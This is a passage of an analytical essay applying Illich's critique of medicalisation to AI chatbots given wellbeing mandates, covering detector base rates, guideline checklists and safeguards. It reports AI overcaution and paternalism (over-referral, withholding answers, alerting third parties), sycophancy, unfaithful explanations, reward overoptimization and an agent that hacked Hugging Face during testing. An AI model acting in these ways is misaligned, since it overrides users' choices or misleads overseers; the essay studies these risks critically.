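Some of Illich's claims about cultural iatrogenesis are empirical. He believed that traditional cultures equipped people to bear pain that modern patients hand over to professionals. Haines, a general practitioner in a Welsh village, pointed out in *Ivan Illich* (1975) that people in pre-industrial societies used opium, alcohol and coca, which suggests that they too wanted relief. They may have met death with more composure, but Illich offers little evidence of this beyond descriptions of their customs.

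Modern medicine can also help people accept limits. In *Ivan Illich and convivial palliative care*, Petriceks (2025) describes an old woman with a narrowed heart valve and failing kidneys, for whom treating one organ endangered the other. He told her family that there might be no real cure and raised the possibility of hospice care. They chose another round of treatment first. In a 2010 Boston trial, Jennifer Temel and colleagues randomly assigned 151 people with advanced lung cancer to early palliative care alongside standard care, or to standard care alone. The early group had a better quality of life, and fewer of them had aggressive treatment near death (33%, compared with 54%), a reduction in overtreatment that Illich thought professionals could not achieve. They also lived about three months longer, though later trials have generally not found longer survival.

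Evidence can settle much of the dispute. Illich was right that medicine did little to lengthen life before 1950, that treatment past a certain point does net harm and that needless prescriptions create dependence. He was wrong that medicine as a whole had passed that point and that professionals never correct it. But no trial can show how much pain a person ought to bear before asking for help, or whether a long life under medical supervision is better than a shorter one without it. Rhodes, who dismissed most of the book, agreed with Illich that people have to put up with some ailments.

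In later life Illich developed a tumour on his face, and a doctor warned him that removing it might leave him unable to speak. He declined the surgery, smoked opium for the pain, and went on lecturing and writing until shortly before his death in 2002.

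## Would an AI system that pursues wellbeing widen its mandate?

Illich distrusted medicine because the institution that treated people also decided what they needed. Companies that build AI chatbots could end up in a similar position. In 2026 two groups of researchers proposed training AI systems to improve people's lives, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, already ask their models to consider users' wellbeing. A system authorised to promote wellbeing might come to treat more and more of ordinary life as part of its mandate, much as medicine did with blood pressure and blood sugar.

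### The case for a wellbeing target

Developers usually finish training a chatbot by asking people to compare answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this works for summaries or computer code, which a user can judge immediately. They think it works badly for advice about relationships or hard decisions, where the answer people want to hear may not be good for them. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but raters who compare single answers would not mark it down.

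Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. In it, a user could ask for a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps think them through or a coach that challenges them. Developers would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later to measure regret, progress towards goals or satisfaction with life.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. A system can obey every prohibition and still do its users little good, so they want developers to treat human flourishing as a technical target at every stage, from the choice of training data onwards. They compare the ideal system to a physician, who promotes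 health as well as preventing disease and leaves the final choice to the patient. Such a system's mandate could widen as medicine's did, since doctors arrived at prehypertension and prediabetes by promoting health among people who felt well.

Both groups warn of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Laukkonen and colleagues say it will result if developers ignore how much people's ideas of a good life vary. Anderson and colleagues make avoiding it one of their three principles, and concede that even a mode people choose can steer them through its defaults and labels.

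The companies' own rules already include milder versions of a wellbeing target. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists human agency and care among the five core values in the version of 29 October 2026. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the user correct it. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI wants the model to check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

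Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* goes further into users' lives, asking Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic or dishonest. If someone says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Amanda Askell, the document's main author, defended this kind of concern in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) as part of an ethics that people share across cultures. "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic," she said.

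### Need, powers and score

An AI system's wellbeing mandate could widen if more people count as needing help, if the system is allowed to do more to help them, or if its provider counts more outcomes as success.

| What widens | A case from medicine | How it could happen with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The American Diabetes Association lowered the bottom of the fasting range for prediabetes from 110 to 100 | "Users in distress" comes to include people who are tired or irritable |
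| Powers | American doctors may now prescribe drugs to low-risk adults at 130/80 | A system that once offered a helpline number begins to withhold answers or alert other people |
| Score | Researchers count cases of diabetes prevented instead of heart attacks prevented | The provider counts answers that fit its guidelines instead of users whose lives improved |

OpenAI made small changes of all three sorts in the autumn of 2025. It was testing a new power for ChatGPT, a system that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, according to a statement by Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, reproduced by Willison (2025). A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) widened the list of needs by adding emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests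 for new models. The score in the same announcement was a 65 to 80% fall in answers that did not fully match the company's own description of a good answer.

Each of these changes has a sensible rationale, and OpenAI announced them. The company widened the mandate, not the system itself. A system would widen its own mandate if it began applying unchanged instructions to milder and milder cases, as a clinician can with unchanged diagnostic criteria.

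### The argument by analogy

The history of disease categories suggests an argument that a wellbeing mandate will widen too far. It has five premises:

1. "Wellbeing" has no fixed boundary.
2. The provider or the system sets the working threshold.
3. People notice missed need but not needless help.
4. Adding mild cases improves the score.
5. Nobody outside can move the threshold back.

Under premises 1 and 2, the threshold can move. Premises 3 and 4 explain why it would move towards milder cases, and premise 5 explains why it would stay there.

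### Where need begins

The constitution of the World Health Organization has defined health since 1948 as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", a standard that hardly anyone meets for long. Laukkonen and colleagues include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships in flourishing. They also describe four families of theory that disagree about what makes a life go well: pleasure, getting what one wants, having certain goods such as friendship, and exercising virtues. A contented recluse does well if pleasure is the measure, but badly if the measure includes goods such as friendship. Even distress is an unreliable sign of need, because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, childbirth and hard athletic training can hurt a great deal and still belong to a good life.

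Some cases are clearer than others. Someone who describes a plan to kill himself tonight needs help on any of these theories, and Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people agree more readily about harm than about flourishing. A mandate confined to emergencies would therefore be harder to stretch than one to help people flourish. The first premise is true of the new proposals but only partly true of the safety measures that providers already have. It also doesn't show that a mandate would widen, since a vague boundary can move inwards as easily as outwards.

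The second premise largely holds today. OpenAI's staff write detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe signs of distress and the answers they want from the model. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, but the company chose them and makes the final decisions. It also sets an age threshold. Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness* describes software that estimates from subtle cues whether a user is under 18. OpenAI ranks the safety of these users above all its other goals for the model. The software could classify an adult who writes like a teenager as a minor, even if he has told it nothing about his age.

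Anthropic's threshold is harder to find because the company prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it concedes that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. Critics of the blood pressure guidelines could dispute the number 130, but Anthropic has no equivalent number for how stressed a programmer must sound before Claude mentions it. Outsiders could only infer the threshold by testing many conversations.

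### A detector for a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 0.1% of whom need help, and software scans their conversations for signs of need. The software's sensitivity is the share of people in need whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. The provider can choose a strict or a loose setting.

| | Strict: 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | Loose: 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
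|---|---|---|
| People in need, flagged | 900,000 | 950,000 |
| People in need, missed | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| People not in need, flagged | 9,990,000 | 49,950,000 |
| Everyone flagged | 10.9 million | 50.9 million |
| Share of those flagged who need help | 8% | 2% |

The detector is fairly accurate on either setting, but people in need are so rare that false alarms far outnumber true ones. The loose setting finds 50,000 more people in need but wrongly flags about 40 million more people, or 800 for each additional person found.

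Whether this does more good than harm depends on how the system responds to the people it flags. If the response helps a quarter of the flagged people who need it, it benefits about 2 in every 100 people flagged on the strict setting and about 1 in 200 on the loose one. By the break-even rule, it is worthwhile only if it does equally serious harm to fewer people than that. Showing a helpline number probably meets this test on both settings, but locking an account or calling the police would almost certainly fail it on both. A provider might reasonably choose the loose setting while the response is mild, then add stronger powers without tightening the setting, and so begin to do more harm than good.

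The premise that missed need is more visible than unneeded help has good support. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users whose delusions grew over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In some of these reports, spouses or friends called the emergency services and the user ended up in hospital or jail. Journalists have nothing comparable to report about the 800 people who received a helpline number they didn't need.

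However, needless help is easier to recognise with an AI system than in medicine. A woman whose screening found a harmless cancer can't tell that it was harmless, but a man who asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets a question about his mood usually knows that he was fine, and he can complain the same day. Turley made his statement in response to strong reactions from users. But people object only to what they notice, and although ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, someone who didn't ask might just get blander answers. The third premise therefore holds best for interventions that users are unlikely to notice, such as a softened answer or an omitted fact.

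### What the score rewards

Whether mild cases improve the score depends on which score the provider uses. Suppose the system's help has no effect, and a month later half of the people in need feel well anyway, as do 95% of the people not in need. Among everyone flagged, 91% will be well on the strict setting and 94% on the loose one. The provider could therefore report a better result by loosening its threshold, without helping anyone. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon again, and the follow-up surveys that Anderson and colleagues propose would be vulnerable to it if providers reported only an average for the people their systems had tried to help.

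OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately picks difficult conversations for its published tests, so that its models don't yet score close to 100%. On one such set, about severe mental health symptoms, the share of answers that fitted its guidelines rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT. Adding easy cases would defeat the purpose of these tests, so the fourth premise fails for them.

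Hard tests may create a different pressure towards widening. Once models handle the obvious emergencies, developers who want a test that still shows failures have to look for subtler ones. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, students began to call milder faces threatening as threatening ones became rare. A chatbot would not drift this way during a day's conversations, because its developers normally don't change its parameters between updates. But the people who choose the next set of hard cases might drift, and the next model would learn from their choices. This is a conjecture, since nobody has run Levari's experiment on AI developers.

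### When nobody can check who needed help

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, 0.15% showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reports more than 800 million weekly users. The percentages therefore represent at least 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though some belong in more than one group.

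OpenAI's method must be much more specific than either setting in the example, or the company must have corrected its estimates for false alarms. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 8 million of 800 million users even if none of them were in trouble. Even at 99.9%, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, two thirds of OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. If the errors fell at random each week, about 5% of users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. The announcement does not give the method's sensitivity or specificity. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

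The larger difficulty is that the 0.1% in the invented example was assumed, but a real provider has to find out how many people need help. Cardiologists can count strokes and heart attacks to check whether a blood pressure threshold picks out the right people. A provider seldom learns what happened to a user after the conversation, and emotional attachment has no obvious event to count. Expert opinion is only a partial substitute. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Deciding from a transcript whether a stranger needs help is unlikely to be easier than rating answers.

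Without an independent test, the detector's output becomes the definition of need. If the provider in the example moved from the strict setting to the loose one, the share of users flagged would rise from 1.1% to 5.1%, and the provider could sincerely say it had found a large unmet need. Critics could not show that the 40 million extra people were false positives, because they would need another standard to judge them by. Similarly, no one could show that a blood pressure of 135 was wrongly classed as high before a panel decided what counted as high.

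The obvious alternative standard is the user's own word. Both proposals weaken it, because they start from the fact that people often want things that are bad for them. Laukkonen and colleagues write that individuals "routinely misjudge what will make them better off". That is true, but the more weight a system gives it, the harder it becomes for a user to establish that he is fine. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a wellbeing mode could flag patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep and "dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions". The last pattern could describe a busy parent who asks for a dinner idea every evening. Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This test gives the parent's view more authority, though the system still has to guess what the parent would conclude on reflection.

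### Who could move the line back

The fifth premise is false as stated. Users can often change how a chatbot treats them, whereas patients can't easily remove a diagnosis from their records. OpenAI (2025) explained in an earlier version of its Model Spec that it makes as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Anyone who still finds ChatGPT intrusive can use a competitor's product. Both companies also publish their rules, so outsiders can criticise them.

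The premise is closer to the truth for the default threshold, which applies to everyone who never changes a setting. The Korean committee that advised against thyroid screening could compare national figures for diagnoses and deaths. A similar committee for chatbots would need providers' data on how often a system flags people and how they fare afterwards. Laukkonen and colleagues describe experiments in which members of the public helped to write a model's principles, but people can agree on principles without knowing where the threshold lies in practice.

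### Pressures in the other direction

The most serious objection to the analogy is that current chatbots tend to miss need rather than find too much of it. Training on users' approval rewards flattery, or sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues cite studies by Myra Cheng and her colleagues in which models endorsed questionable views of a situation far more often than people did, and in which flattering models made users more dependent and less inclined to act considerately towards others. OpenAI withdrew an update because it was too flattering. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is in trouble misses that user's need, so the analogy probably gets the direction of the error wrong for the standard chatbots of 2026.

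Flattery can also widen a category. Many people welcome a medical label, as the campaigns for post-traumatic stress disorder and chronic fatigue syndrome showed. Someone who suspects that an unhappy month was depression may be pleased when a chatbot agrees, and a rater comparing two answers might prefer the one that agrees. This argument is a weaker reply to the two proposals, which aim to remove the pressure to please.

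Providers also lose users by meddling. Anderson and colleagues report that people complained when a chatbot was too affirming and again when its successor seemed cold. They expect a backlash against a chatbot that moralised by default, which is one reason they propose a separate mode. Hospitals face little such pressure, since people seldom leave a doctor for being too thorough. Commercial self-interest should restrain obvious interventions, but a friendly question about the user's sleep may annoy nobody and prolong the conversation. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better.

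An AI system also doesn't earn a fee for a diagnosis. This removes the motive behind disease mongering, at least until its provider takes commission for referring users to a clinic. Other causes of widening remain. A provider that fears blame for a missed suicide has much the same motive as a doctor who orders a scan to be safe.

Medicine's experience suggests that the warnings against paternalism in the proposals and in the companies' rules offer limited protection. Prehypertension came with a warning that it was not a disease, but in 2017 a new panel moved many of the people who had it into stage 1 hypertension.

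### What researchers have observed

Some evidence suggests that automated advice errs towards sending people to doctors. In a 2015 audit in the BMJ, Hannah Semigran and her colleagues tested 23 online symptom checkers on standard descriptions of patients. The checkers gave suitable advice about where to seek care in 80% of emergencies, but in only 33% of cases where the patient could have managed alone. Self-care is the lowest level of advice, so every error in those cases was a recommendation to see a doctor unnecessarily.

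These programs were much simpler than today's chatbots. In 2024 Christopher Williams and his colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, notes from emergency department visits and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. Both models were less accurate than a junior doctor and tended to recommend these too often. The models are now several generations old and the questions were medical, so the result is weak evidence about how a current system would handle a stressed or lonely user.

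Anthropic worries that training Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach the model that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. This habit of over-referral would be an AI version of defensive medicine, and it could spread well beyond emotional topics. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not as something it has observed.

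Constant overcaution is also different from widening, which happens over time. To detect widening, researchers would have to run the same conversations through successive versions of a model and count how often each one intervened. Fabiano and Haslam made a similar comparison of successive DSM editions. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating tests after each major update, mainly to see whether a model has become more or less agreeable. Their paper, OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's constitution contain no example of an AI system widening its own wellbeing mandate. For now the argument is a prediction from analogy, and its weakest premises are that needless help goes unnoticed and that nobody outside can correct it.

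In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA connects the October revision of the Model Spec with the scrutiny that followed. A break-in like this crosses a boundary that everyone can identify afterwards, but a chatbot could come to treat ordinary tiredness as distress without breaking any rule, because its instructions already tell it to care about the user's wellbeing.

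## What could keep a mandate from widening, in medicine and in AI

Doctors have devised several checks to keep disease definitions from widening without good reason. Some are rules for guideline panels, others rely on doctors being free to disagree, and one is a duty to the individual patient. Most have an equivalent for an AI system that promotes wellbeing, and researchers have proposed further safeguards for AI that have no close medical precedent. The medical checks have worked only in part, and their failures suggest how the AI versions might fail.

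### An account before the change

For a long time, panels had no agreed list of questions to answer before changing a disease definition. Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017) tried to supply one in *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*. Their 13-member working group included people from WHO and from the Guidelines International Network, an association of bodies that write guidelines. They found 12 possible issues in the literature and, after rounds of written feedback and a one-day meeting, produced a checklist of eight items.

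*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset criterion* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) applied the checklist to a decision the DSM-5 panel had already made. Under the previous edition, a diagnosis of ADHD required some symptoms that had caused impairment before age 7. DSM-5 requires several symptoms before age 12, whether or not they caused impairment then.

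| Item | What a panel should establish | What the ADHD panel had |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Exactly what will change | A later age of onset and no requirement of early impairment |
| 2. Numbers | How many more or fewer people will have the condition | One study of British twins, covering only the change of age |
| 3. Trigger | Why the definition needs changing | Criticism of the cutoff at 7 as arbitrary |
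| 4. Prognosis | Whether the new definition predicts important outcomes better | Eleven studies with mixed results, none of them about the people added |
| 5. Precision | Whether doctors who apply the definition agree with each other, and with themselves later | Three studies of how consistently people recalled when symptoms began |
| 6. Benefit | What the added people gain | Two drug studies without an untreated group |
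| 7. Harm | What the added people lose | Side effects in one study, and nothing on harm from the diagnosis |
| 8. Balance | Whether the gains outweigh the losses | Too little evidence to judge |

In the twin study, 66 children met the criteria with symptoms that began before 7, and raising the age to 12 added only two. This supports the panel's view that the increase would be negligible. But the researchers had assessed the twins at both ages, while a doctor seeing a 30-year-old has to rely on memories of childhood. The study also did not measure the effect of dropping the impairment requirement, which may well matter more.

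Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have done more work than it published. Two of the four reviewers had also helped to write the checklist, so this was not an independent test of its usefulness. *Reforming disease definitions* (Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar exercise on the 2017 definition of hypertension. It concluded that some people at high risk would benefit, but that most of those newly diagnosed could only be harmed by the label. Both exercises took place after the definitions had been decided, so neither shows that a panel using the checklist would have chosen differently.

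A panel would also use the checklist only when it formally changes a definition. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* notes that a disease can also change when doctors adopt a new test or when their implicit threshold shifts. CT scans widened what counts as pulmonary embolism without any panel's decision.

This gap would be larger for a chatbot. A provider could complete the eight items whenever it rewrote its guide to signs of distress, but a new version of the model might classify milder messages as distress even if the guide stayed the same. The provider would therefore need to compare the old and new versions on the same conversations, and complete the checklist whenever the new one intervened noticeably more often.

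### A chatbot that looks for loneliness

An example with invented figures shows how the checklist would apply. A companion chatbot, which people use mainly for company, has 10 million users and discusses loneliness only with the 1 million who raise the subject. Its provider now wants it to infer loneliness from how people write, for instance from late-night messages or few mentions of friends, and to respond with daily check-ins and suggestions for meeting people.

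1. Definition: "lonely" used to mean that the user had said so, and would now mean a high score on the provider's software.
2. Numbers: the chatbot would act on 3 million people instead of 1 million.
3. Trigger: evidence that lonely people seldom mention it would be a good reason for the change. The discovery that people keep their subscriptions longer when the chatbot checks on them would be a bad one.
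4. Prognosis: the provider would need to show that the 2 million added people are more likely than other users to become depressed or isolated over the next year.
5. Precision: a nurse who scores as lonely during a week of night shifts, and not the week after, shows that the software is partly measuring shifts. The provider could also compare the scores with a standard loneliness questionnaire.
6. Benefit: a month later, 5 in 100 of the added people are less lonely than they would have been without the check-ins.
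7. Harm: 3 in 100 are lonelier, because they now talk to the chatbot on evenings when they would have called a friend. Others are embarrassed or annoyed.
8. Balance: if the 5 and the 3 are equally serious and the annoyance is trivial, the change helps 100,000 people and harms 60,000, a net gain of 40,000.

On these figures the provider could defend the change. But item 5 would have shown that only 500,000 of the 2 million say they are lonely when asked, and check-ins can hardly cure loneliness in the rest. If all the benefit goes to those 500,000 and the harm falls evenly, the chatbot could ask people whether they are lonely and offer check-ins only to those who say yes. It would still help 100,000 people but harm only 15,000, for a net gain of 85,000. Even if half of the lonely people denied it, the net gain would be 42,500, slightly more than under the original plan.

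The checklist would therefore have led the provider to a better change without forbidding the original one. It would work this way only if the answers to items 6 and 7 were honest, and the provider has to collect those answers itself and may prefer not to know them.

### Panels free of financial ties

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) contains the best-known American rules on conflicts of interest in guideline panels. Candidates should declare their interests in writing before they are appointed, and members should explain to each other how these interests could affect particular recommendations. They should also sell relevant investments and stop doing marketing work. No more than a minority of members should have conflicts, the chair should have none, and funders should play no part in writing the guideline. Specialists with conflicts can still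 advise the panel without joining it.

Organisations have adopted these rules unevenly. Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, examined 36 organisations with public policies. Of these, 33 required disclosure, but only one met all seven rules that the researchers could check.

Organisations also broke the rules they had adopted. Of the 16 that required a majority without conflicts, 12 published at least one guideline that violated the rule, as did 10 of the 15 that required a chair without conflicts. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, an earlier study of guidelines from 2012, found that 25 of 41 organisations broke their own majority rule. The two studies used different methods, but their results show no sign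 of improvement.

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, but it depends on people's candour. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry*, a study of American eye-care guidelines, found that 6 of 30 chairs and co-chairs had declared financial ties, while 21 appeared in a federal database of payments from companies. Some totals were trivial, such as one chair's of about $62, but another chair received nearly $80,000.

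The federal database, Open Payments, may have done more than the rules alone. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes widely used American cancer guidelines, bars panel members who receive more than $20,000 a year from one company or $50,000 from all companies, not counting research funding or meals. In 2016 outside researchers used the database to show that some members had exceeded these limits. Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*, found that more than 80% of members above the limits kept their seats for another year in 2014–2015, compared with 47% in 2017–2020. Among members within the limits, the share stayed near 89%. The researchers could not tell why members left, but such a large change soon after public criticism is unlikely to be a coincidence.

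Professional interests can matter as well as financial ones. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues), the review that found a modest effect of financial ties, also reports a study of breast screening guidelines. Those with a radiologist among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, though with only 12 guidelines this could be chance. The Institute of Medicine cites a review in which people who performed a procedure thought it appropriate in more situations than others did.

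For an AI system, the equivalent rule would have people who earn nothing from the provider decide what counts as need. An outside panel could set the threshold, with the company's experts as advisers.

Such a panel would still depend on the provider for nearly all its data. AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, so an outsider could not easily find out which psychologists advise which companies.

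### Bodies that may refuse

No single authority defines disease, so a professional body that dislikes a definition can decline to use it, as the American family physicians did with the 2017 blood pressure threshold. Moynihan and colleagues report that the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners also rejected a wider definition of gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. They estimate that the change could have doubled the number of women diagnosed.

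A refusal binds only the members of the body that makes it, and binds them loosely. The American cardiologists kept their threshold in 2025 despite the family physicians' objections. But refusals give individual doctors a respectable alternative and keep the question open until better evidence arrives.

Laukkonen and colleagues want something like this for AI, which they call polycentric governance. Many legitimate centres of oversight, rather than one company or government, would decide what flourishing means. They mention public constitutions, audits, procedures for settling disputes, and markets for middleware (software from other suppliers that sits between a user and a model). A church, a patients' group or a national regulator could then set its own rules for when a chatbot should bring up someone's mood.

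These centres might be less independent than they look. Hundreds of companion apps can run on the same few models, so a change in how one model identifies loneliness would affect every app that uses it at once. A professional college that rejects a definition can also rely on its members to understand the dispute, but few users would learn that their app had adopted a new threshold.

### Treating risk instead of the label

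Doctors can also base treatment on a person's risk, regardless of what the condition is called. They use FRAX to do this for bones, and the European cardiologists do it for systolic blood pressure between 130 and 139 mmHg. *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, a narrative review, explains that people with milder disease gain less from treatment.

Under this arrangement, a wider label need not lead to more drug treatment. The arrangement has worked reasonably well in Europe. But risk thresholds can move just as diagnostic ones can, and in the United States the 2025 panel lowered its risk threshold and recommended drugs even for most people below it.

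A chatbot that followed this principle would estimate how likely a user was to come to harm, and how much a check-in would lower that chance, whether or not he counted as "lonely". It would then not bother a man who likes living alone. But providers have no record of harm from loneliness to base these estimates on, and building one would mean following people's private lives for years. Without that record, the chatbot would in effect be using the "lonely" label as its estimate of risk.

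### Leaving some people untreated

In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but in a trial of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 treated patients had died after about ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991). Without the placebo group, doctors would have kept seeing steadier heart traces and assuming the drugs helped.

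Researchers can test a definition in the same way. In New Zealand, Caroline Crowther and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 4,061 pregnant women to be assessed under either a wider or a narrower definition of gestational diabetes. Under the wider definition, 15.3% of women were diagnosed, compared with 6.1% under the narrower one. The main outcome, the share of babies born unusually large, was almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.9%. Women assessed under the wider definition had more induced labours and used more health services.

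The wider definition appeared to help the women between the two thresholds, although the overall result seems to count against it. About 6% of those who were diagnosed and treated had unusually large babies, compared with about 18% of those who weren't. These women made up about a tenth of the trial, so even a real benefit of this size would change the overall figure by only about one percentage point, which a trial of 4,000 women can't reliably detect. To judge a new threshold, we need to compare outcomes among the people it adds.

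An AI provider could easily run this kind of trial. When it lowers its threshold for responding, it could have the system respond to a random half of the people added and not to the rest. Comparing the two halves would reveal any Will Rogers effect in the provider's figures. Everyone above the old threshold would still get help, so the provider would not be withholding it in emergencies.

But the trial might have to be enormous. In the earlier example of a billion users, the looser setting added about 40 million people, of whom 1 in 800 needed help. If the response helped a quarter of those in need, the share of the added people who felt well a month later would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, from about 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need nearly 8 million people in each group, all answering the follow-up question. Only the provider could attempt a trial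 that large. A few thousand satisfied users would not be enough to show that such a change had helped.

Smaller trials can still answer simpler questions. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to have either a discussion of a personal matter or a casual conversation with a chatbot. Three quarters of those who received advice said they had followed it, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than the others.

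### A duty to hold back

The Belgian family doctor Marc Jamoulle proposed quaternary prevention in 1986. Doctors already distinguished between preventing a disease, catching it early and limiting its complications. Jamoulle added a fourth task, protecting people from medicine itself, especially patients who feel ill but have no disease. The World Organisation of Family Doctors (WONCA) has since made this part of a family doctor's job. In a passage that Moynihan and colleagues quote, general practice includes "protecting patients from the harm which may ensue through unnecessary screening, testing, and treatment".

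Doctors have better tools for this duty with drugs than with diagnoses. In a Canadian trial, pharmacists sent older patients a leaflet about a medicine that was doing them more harm than good, such as a sleeping pill, and wrote to their doctors. Six months later, 43% of these patients had stopped taking it, compared with 12% of those under usual care (Martin and colleagues, 2018). Moynihan and colleagues propose a similar "diagnosis review", in which a family doctor removes the diagnoses that no longer help a patient. They also suggest delaying some diagnoses and making others temporary. They concede that the evidence for their proposals is not yet mature.

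The same ideas would suit a chatbot. Its guess that somebody is lonely could expire after two weeks unless the person confirmed it. It could regularly ask whether its check-ins were still welcome, and stop them if the person didn't answer. The provider could also record each time the chatbot decided to leave someone alone, and count the decision as a success if the person turned out to be fine.

The duty to protect people from too much help could backfire if it became another reason to intervene. A system has to watch for signs of too much help, and the wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues describe would flag dependence on the assistant. Telling a user that he relies on the chatbot too much gives him a new problem. Family doctors have an advantage here because they often disagree with the specialists who made the diagnosis, whereas a chatbot that reviews its own judgements is more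 likely to confirm them.

### Modes, reasons and goals

Most safeguards that AI researchers suggest give users control. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode in which a system that disagrees with a user should briefly explain why, citing his stated goals or evidence. He should be able to overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode. Interventions should start with a nudge and become stronger only when more is at stake. Providers should disclose what each mode optimises, such as engagement or long-term outcomes, so that auditors can compare the system's behaviour with its purpose.

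An opt-in mode protects everyone who doesn't opt in, and no guideline panel can offer that protection. It would weaken if a provider recommended the mode to every new user, and weaken further if the mode became the default. Stated reasons are useful only if they are the real ones. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give plausible explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In one experiment, they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

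Laukkonen and colleagues emphasise who sets the goals. In what they call consented guidance, a user authorises the system to help align his immediate actions with his deeper aims. They call it technocratic imposition when someone else defines or enforces those aims. They accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions. Under consented guidance, a user who had asked for help with finishing a thesis could object if the chatbot turned to his love life, because that would be outside the goal he had written. A broad goal such as "I want to be happier" offers less protection, because almost anything could fall within it.

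### A role with edges

Other researchers would limit an AI system's mandate to its job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues, argues that developers should align a system with standards appropriate to its social role, rather than with the preferences of a user or of humanity, and that the people affected by the role should negotiate those standards. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), by Brian Earp and colleagues, develops a related idea. It examines how far the norms of human relationships, such as those between teacher and pupil, should apply to an AI system in a similar position.

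People limit most professions to a defined role. An accountant who notices that a client looks tired may say something kind, but she doesn't start a treatment plan, and the client could rightly complain if she did. An AI tax assistant with such a role could give a helpline number in an emergency and otherwise keep to tax. It would also be much easier to check whether the assistant was exceeding its role than whether it was promoting wellbeing correctly.

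Roles can also widen without any change of job title, as the doctor's did in Zola's account. They protect people least where protection is most needed, because a companion or a general-purpose assistant has a role with hardly any limits. Negotiation could set some, such as a rule that a companion never contacts third parties, but somebody has to decide who takes part, which brings back the problem of conflicts of interest on panels.

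### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A system can also do harm by pursuing a reasonable target too hard. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) trained language models to raise a score that only approximated the quality they wanted. As training continued, the score kept rising while the quality rose and then fell. This resembles Illich's counterproductivity.

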